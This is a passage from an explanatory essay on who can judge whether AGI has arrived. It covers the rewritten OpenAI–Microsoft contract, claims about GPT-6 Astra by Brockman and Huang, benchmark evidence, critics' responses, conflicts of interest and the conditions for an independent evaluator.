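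The companies dropped the arrangement on 27 April 2026, apparently before any panel had ruled. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Willison takes this to be the end of the AGI clause. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate reason for the new deal was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service. The change therefore doesn't prove that the companies had found the panel unworkable.

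The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the old clause with early catastrophe bonds, which pass the financial risk of a disaster from insurers to investors. Vague wording in one such deal led to a five-year legal fight after a hurricane in 2008, and the industry has since moved towards triggers that are easy to observe, such as the wind passing a certain speed at a named weather station. OpenAI and Microsoft similarly chose a date and a maximum payment, which anyone can check, so the payments no longer depend on deciding whether AGI has arrived.

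### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" when the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. He told them that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Goldstuck reports in *AI is now superior to humans* that when reporters pressed him, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI did not claim on its launch page that Astra was AGI.

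A formal declaration under the October 2025 terms would have gone to the expert panel and might have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. By September, a declaration no longer had those effects, so Brockman could give a personal opinion without starting a contract dispute.

On 6 September, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", crediting Astra. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, tried to explain why investors didn't care.

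Huang had already said in March that AGI had been achieved. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, contrasts that claim with research papers that reached the opposite conclusion. Huang's standard in March was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, according to R&D World. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. If AGI already existed in March, a model released in September can't have been the first to reach it. Huang may have been using a stricter standard by September, but he didn't give one.

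ARC Prize, whose ARC-AGI-3 benchmark supplied much of the evidence for the September claims, said it was "not claiming" that Astra was AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, so even a perfect score would leave most human skills untested.

This may have surprised readers of Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, which covered the benchmark's launch that spring. But ARC Prize says it made clear at the time that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. In the foundation's view, an AGI must be able to pass the benchmark, but other systems might pass it too. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, with which Astra fell well short of a perfect score.

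### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra with the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed over several decades. In a report of 10 September, the society found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. It also concluded that no generally accepted test of AGI exists.

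Some proposed tests are very different from a benchmark. In the Coffee Test, attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. Nils Nilsson's employment test measures whether machines can do the jobs people are paid to do. In the Lovelace Test, a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it.

The AGI Society found that Astra's published results support some proposed components of general intelligence, but that nobody had directly tested the model on others. For both Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, its table lists only "prior GPT evidence" and no result for Astra. Evidence from earlier models is reasonable for the imitation game, since a newer model would probably do at least as well in a short chat, but it isn't a measurement of Astra. The missing results also don't show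 that Astra lacks the untested abilities.

The society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe how fluids move. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and OpenAI used Astra only to put it in formal language and check it. If one model proves a theorem and another fills in a tax return, the company hasn't shown that either can do both.

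Astra's scores on work tasks are the results most relevant to OpenAI's own definition. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of complex professional tasks in real software, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's 18.1%. Without a human baseline, these scores can't show whether Astra outperforms people at this work.

### How researchers responded

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was very confident that Astra would fail at some trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He thinks ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence and that there may never be a single test for AGI. His prediction is easy to check, and such failures would be strong evidence against a claim that Astra matches every human ability. They would be weaker evidence against a claim about most economically valuable work,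 since few people are paid to do what an eight-year-old can.

Rebecca Johnson doesn't believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition or measure is stable enough to judge it by. That is a good reason to reject Brockman's claim as unproven, but an equally good reason not to say that Astra isn't AGI.

Researchers who worked on AGI long before OpenAI existed disagree as well. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster, and that it still lacks a creative spark. The lack of creativity is a serious objection, but his first remark is a surprisingly strong endorsement, because a system that could do everything Goertzel can, only faster, would be at a human level by most definitions. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objects that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to absorb the whole internet or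 use so much computing power. As with the chess master who took ten years to learn, this objection is more about efficiency than about what Astra can do.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, replied to Huang within hours. He complained that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions and was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Marcus pointed instead to ten tasks from his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. The two had agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality.

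In the post *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consulting firm Forrester accuses Marcus of raising the standard for AGI. Marcus had helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard, and then turned to ten tasks that Forrester thinks are closer to superintelligence. Three of them call for a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. A system can fail only two tasks and still pass, so it must complete at least one of these three, which hardly any adult could do.

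Forrester is right that the ten tasks are a much harder standard. But the bet dates from the end of 2024, before the definition, so Marcus didn't invent the tasks in response to Astra. He had two published standards and cited the harder one.

### From AGI to superintelligence

By November, the claims had gone beyond AGI. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century problem about the zeros of the zeta function. Two days later, Elon Musk declared on X that undeniable superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out that he named no model and gave no specific evidence.

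A correct proof would be an extraordinary achievement, but in a single field and with a mathematician's help. Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes a user who answered that a 17-year-old has already had 17 years of training. LeCun's examples all involve acting in the physical world, so they count against the claim that AI now surpasses people at everything, but not against the claim that it is better at mathematics.

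### Who gains from the answer?

Nearly everyone who has given a verdict has an interest in it. Nvidia made the chips that trained Astra and invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the claim in reply to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Texas, who had called the site "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe was trying to raise about $3 billion at the time. Musk is also heavily invested in AI.

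Benchmark makers can have reasons both to understate and to overstate AI progress. ARC Prize, whose website has carried the slogan "AGI remains unsolved", exists to measure the gap between AI and AGI and would need a new purpose if the gap closed. But it also needs companies' cooperation to test their models before release. OpenAI's launch page for Astra quoted the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, calling Astra "the best model we've ever tested". ARC Prize published the less flattering Standard score on the same day, which suggests that the relationship didn't stop it from reporting unfavorable results.

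Critics have positions to protect too. Marcus has argued against the approach behind language models for more than two decades and would find it awkward to concede. LeCun co-founded a start-up that is developing an alternative to language models. Goertzel leads a foundation that pursues its own route to AGI. The academics have less money at stake, but their reputations may depend on what they have said before.

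A conflict of interest doesn't make a claim false, but it does affect how much we learn from hearing it. Suppose AGI seems equally likely to have arrived or not, and a chip supplier would announce it with 90% probability if it had and 60% if it hadn't. The announcement changes the odds to

0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 to 1

which is a probability of 60%. Now suppose a prominent sceptic would announce it with 30% probability if it had arrived and 2% if it hadn't. The sceptic's announcement would change the odds to 15 to 1, or about 94%. These figures are invented, but they show why a statement against the speaker's interest deserves more weight.

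ARC Prize had expected that AI would still need more moves than people even when it could finish the games, and it acknowledged in its analysis of Astra that Astra had proved this wrong. Altman's recent description of AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term" is harder to interpret. It sounds like a concession, because his company had long promoted the idea, but dismissing the term would also make it harder to hold OpenAI to its charter.

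### What independence requires

An independent evaluator needs its own funding, because thorough testing is expensive. ARC Prize ran Astra at six reasoning settings with each harness, and the published costs add up to about $358,500. If testing each of the ten faculties in Google DeepMind's framework cost as much, evaluating a single model would cost about $3.6 million. A developer could cover much of this by giving the evaluator free use of its model, but the evaluator would then have a reason to avoid displeasing the developer.

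An evaluator also needs access to the model. Companies can withdraw a model before researchers have finished studying it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Ideally, an independent evaluator would be guaranteed access for a fixed period to the version customers use, along with enough information about its training to look for test questions that leaked into the training data.

The tasks have to stay unpublished, and the developer shouldn't see them either. This is difficult when the model runs on the developer's computers, because every question passes through them. The evaluator can ask the developer not to store the questions, but writing new ones for each test may be safer.

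Finally, the evaluator must be free to publish its findings and disclose who paid for the work. OpenAI paid for most of the original FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI's contract kept it from disclosing this until around the time OpenAI announced a record score in December 2024. Readers of the benchmark's first announcement therefore lacked information they needed to judge later scores, though this doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems. Epoch has since disclosed OpenAI's role and withheld some problems from OpenAI.

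The expert panel in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft might have met all these conditions or none, since the only public information about its relationship to the two companies was the word "independent". Even a panel independent of both companies could include people with a public position to defend. One remedy would be to include members who disagree and have them agree on the tasks and the pass mark before anyone sees a result, roughly as Marcus and Brundage did in their bet.

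Independence doesn't guarantee competence. A retired judge with no shares in any technology company might be impartial but still not know whether the test questions had leaked into a model's training data.

### No official judge

No law or public body appears to appoint anyone to decide whether a model has reached a human cognitive level, and The Next Web reports that no regulator certifies AGI. ARC Prize says its mission includes guiding regulators, but it gave itself that role and has no official powers.

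Recent US state laws and voluntary accords provide for outside auditors, but these auditors examine whether companies follow sound safety practices. A company could pass or fail such an audit whether or not its model has reached the human level.

If OpenAI had declared AGI under its old contract with Microsoft, and Microsoft had challenged the declaration, a court might have had to consider the claim. The judge would have been interpreting the companies' agreed definition of AGI. If that definition had been $100 billion in profits, the ruling could have been legally correct without anyone testing whether the model could reason, learn or remember.
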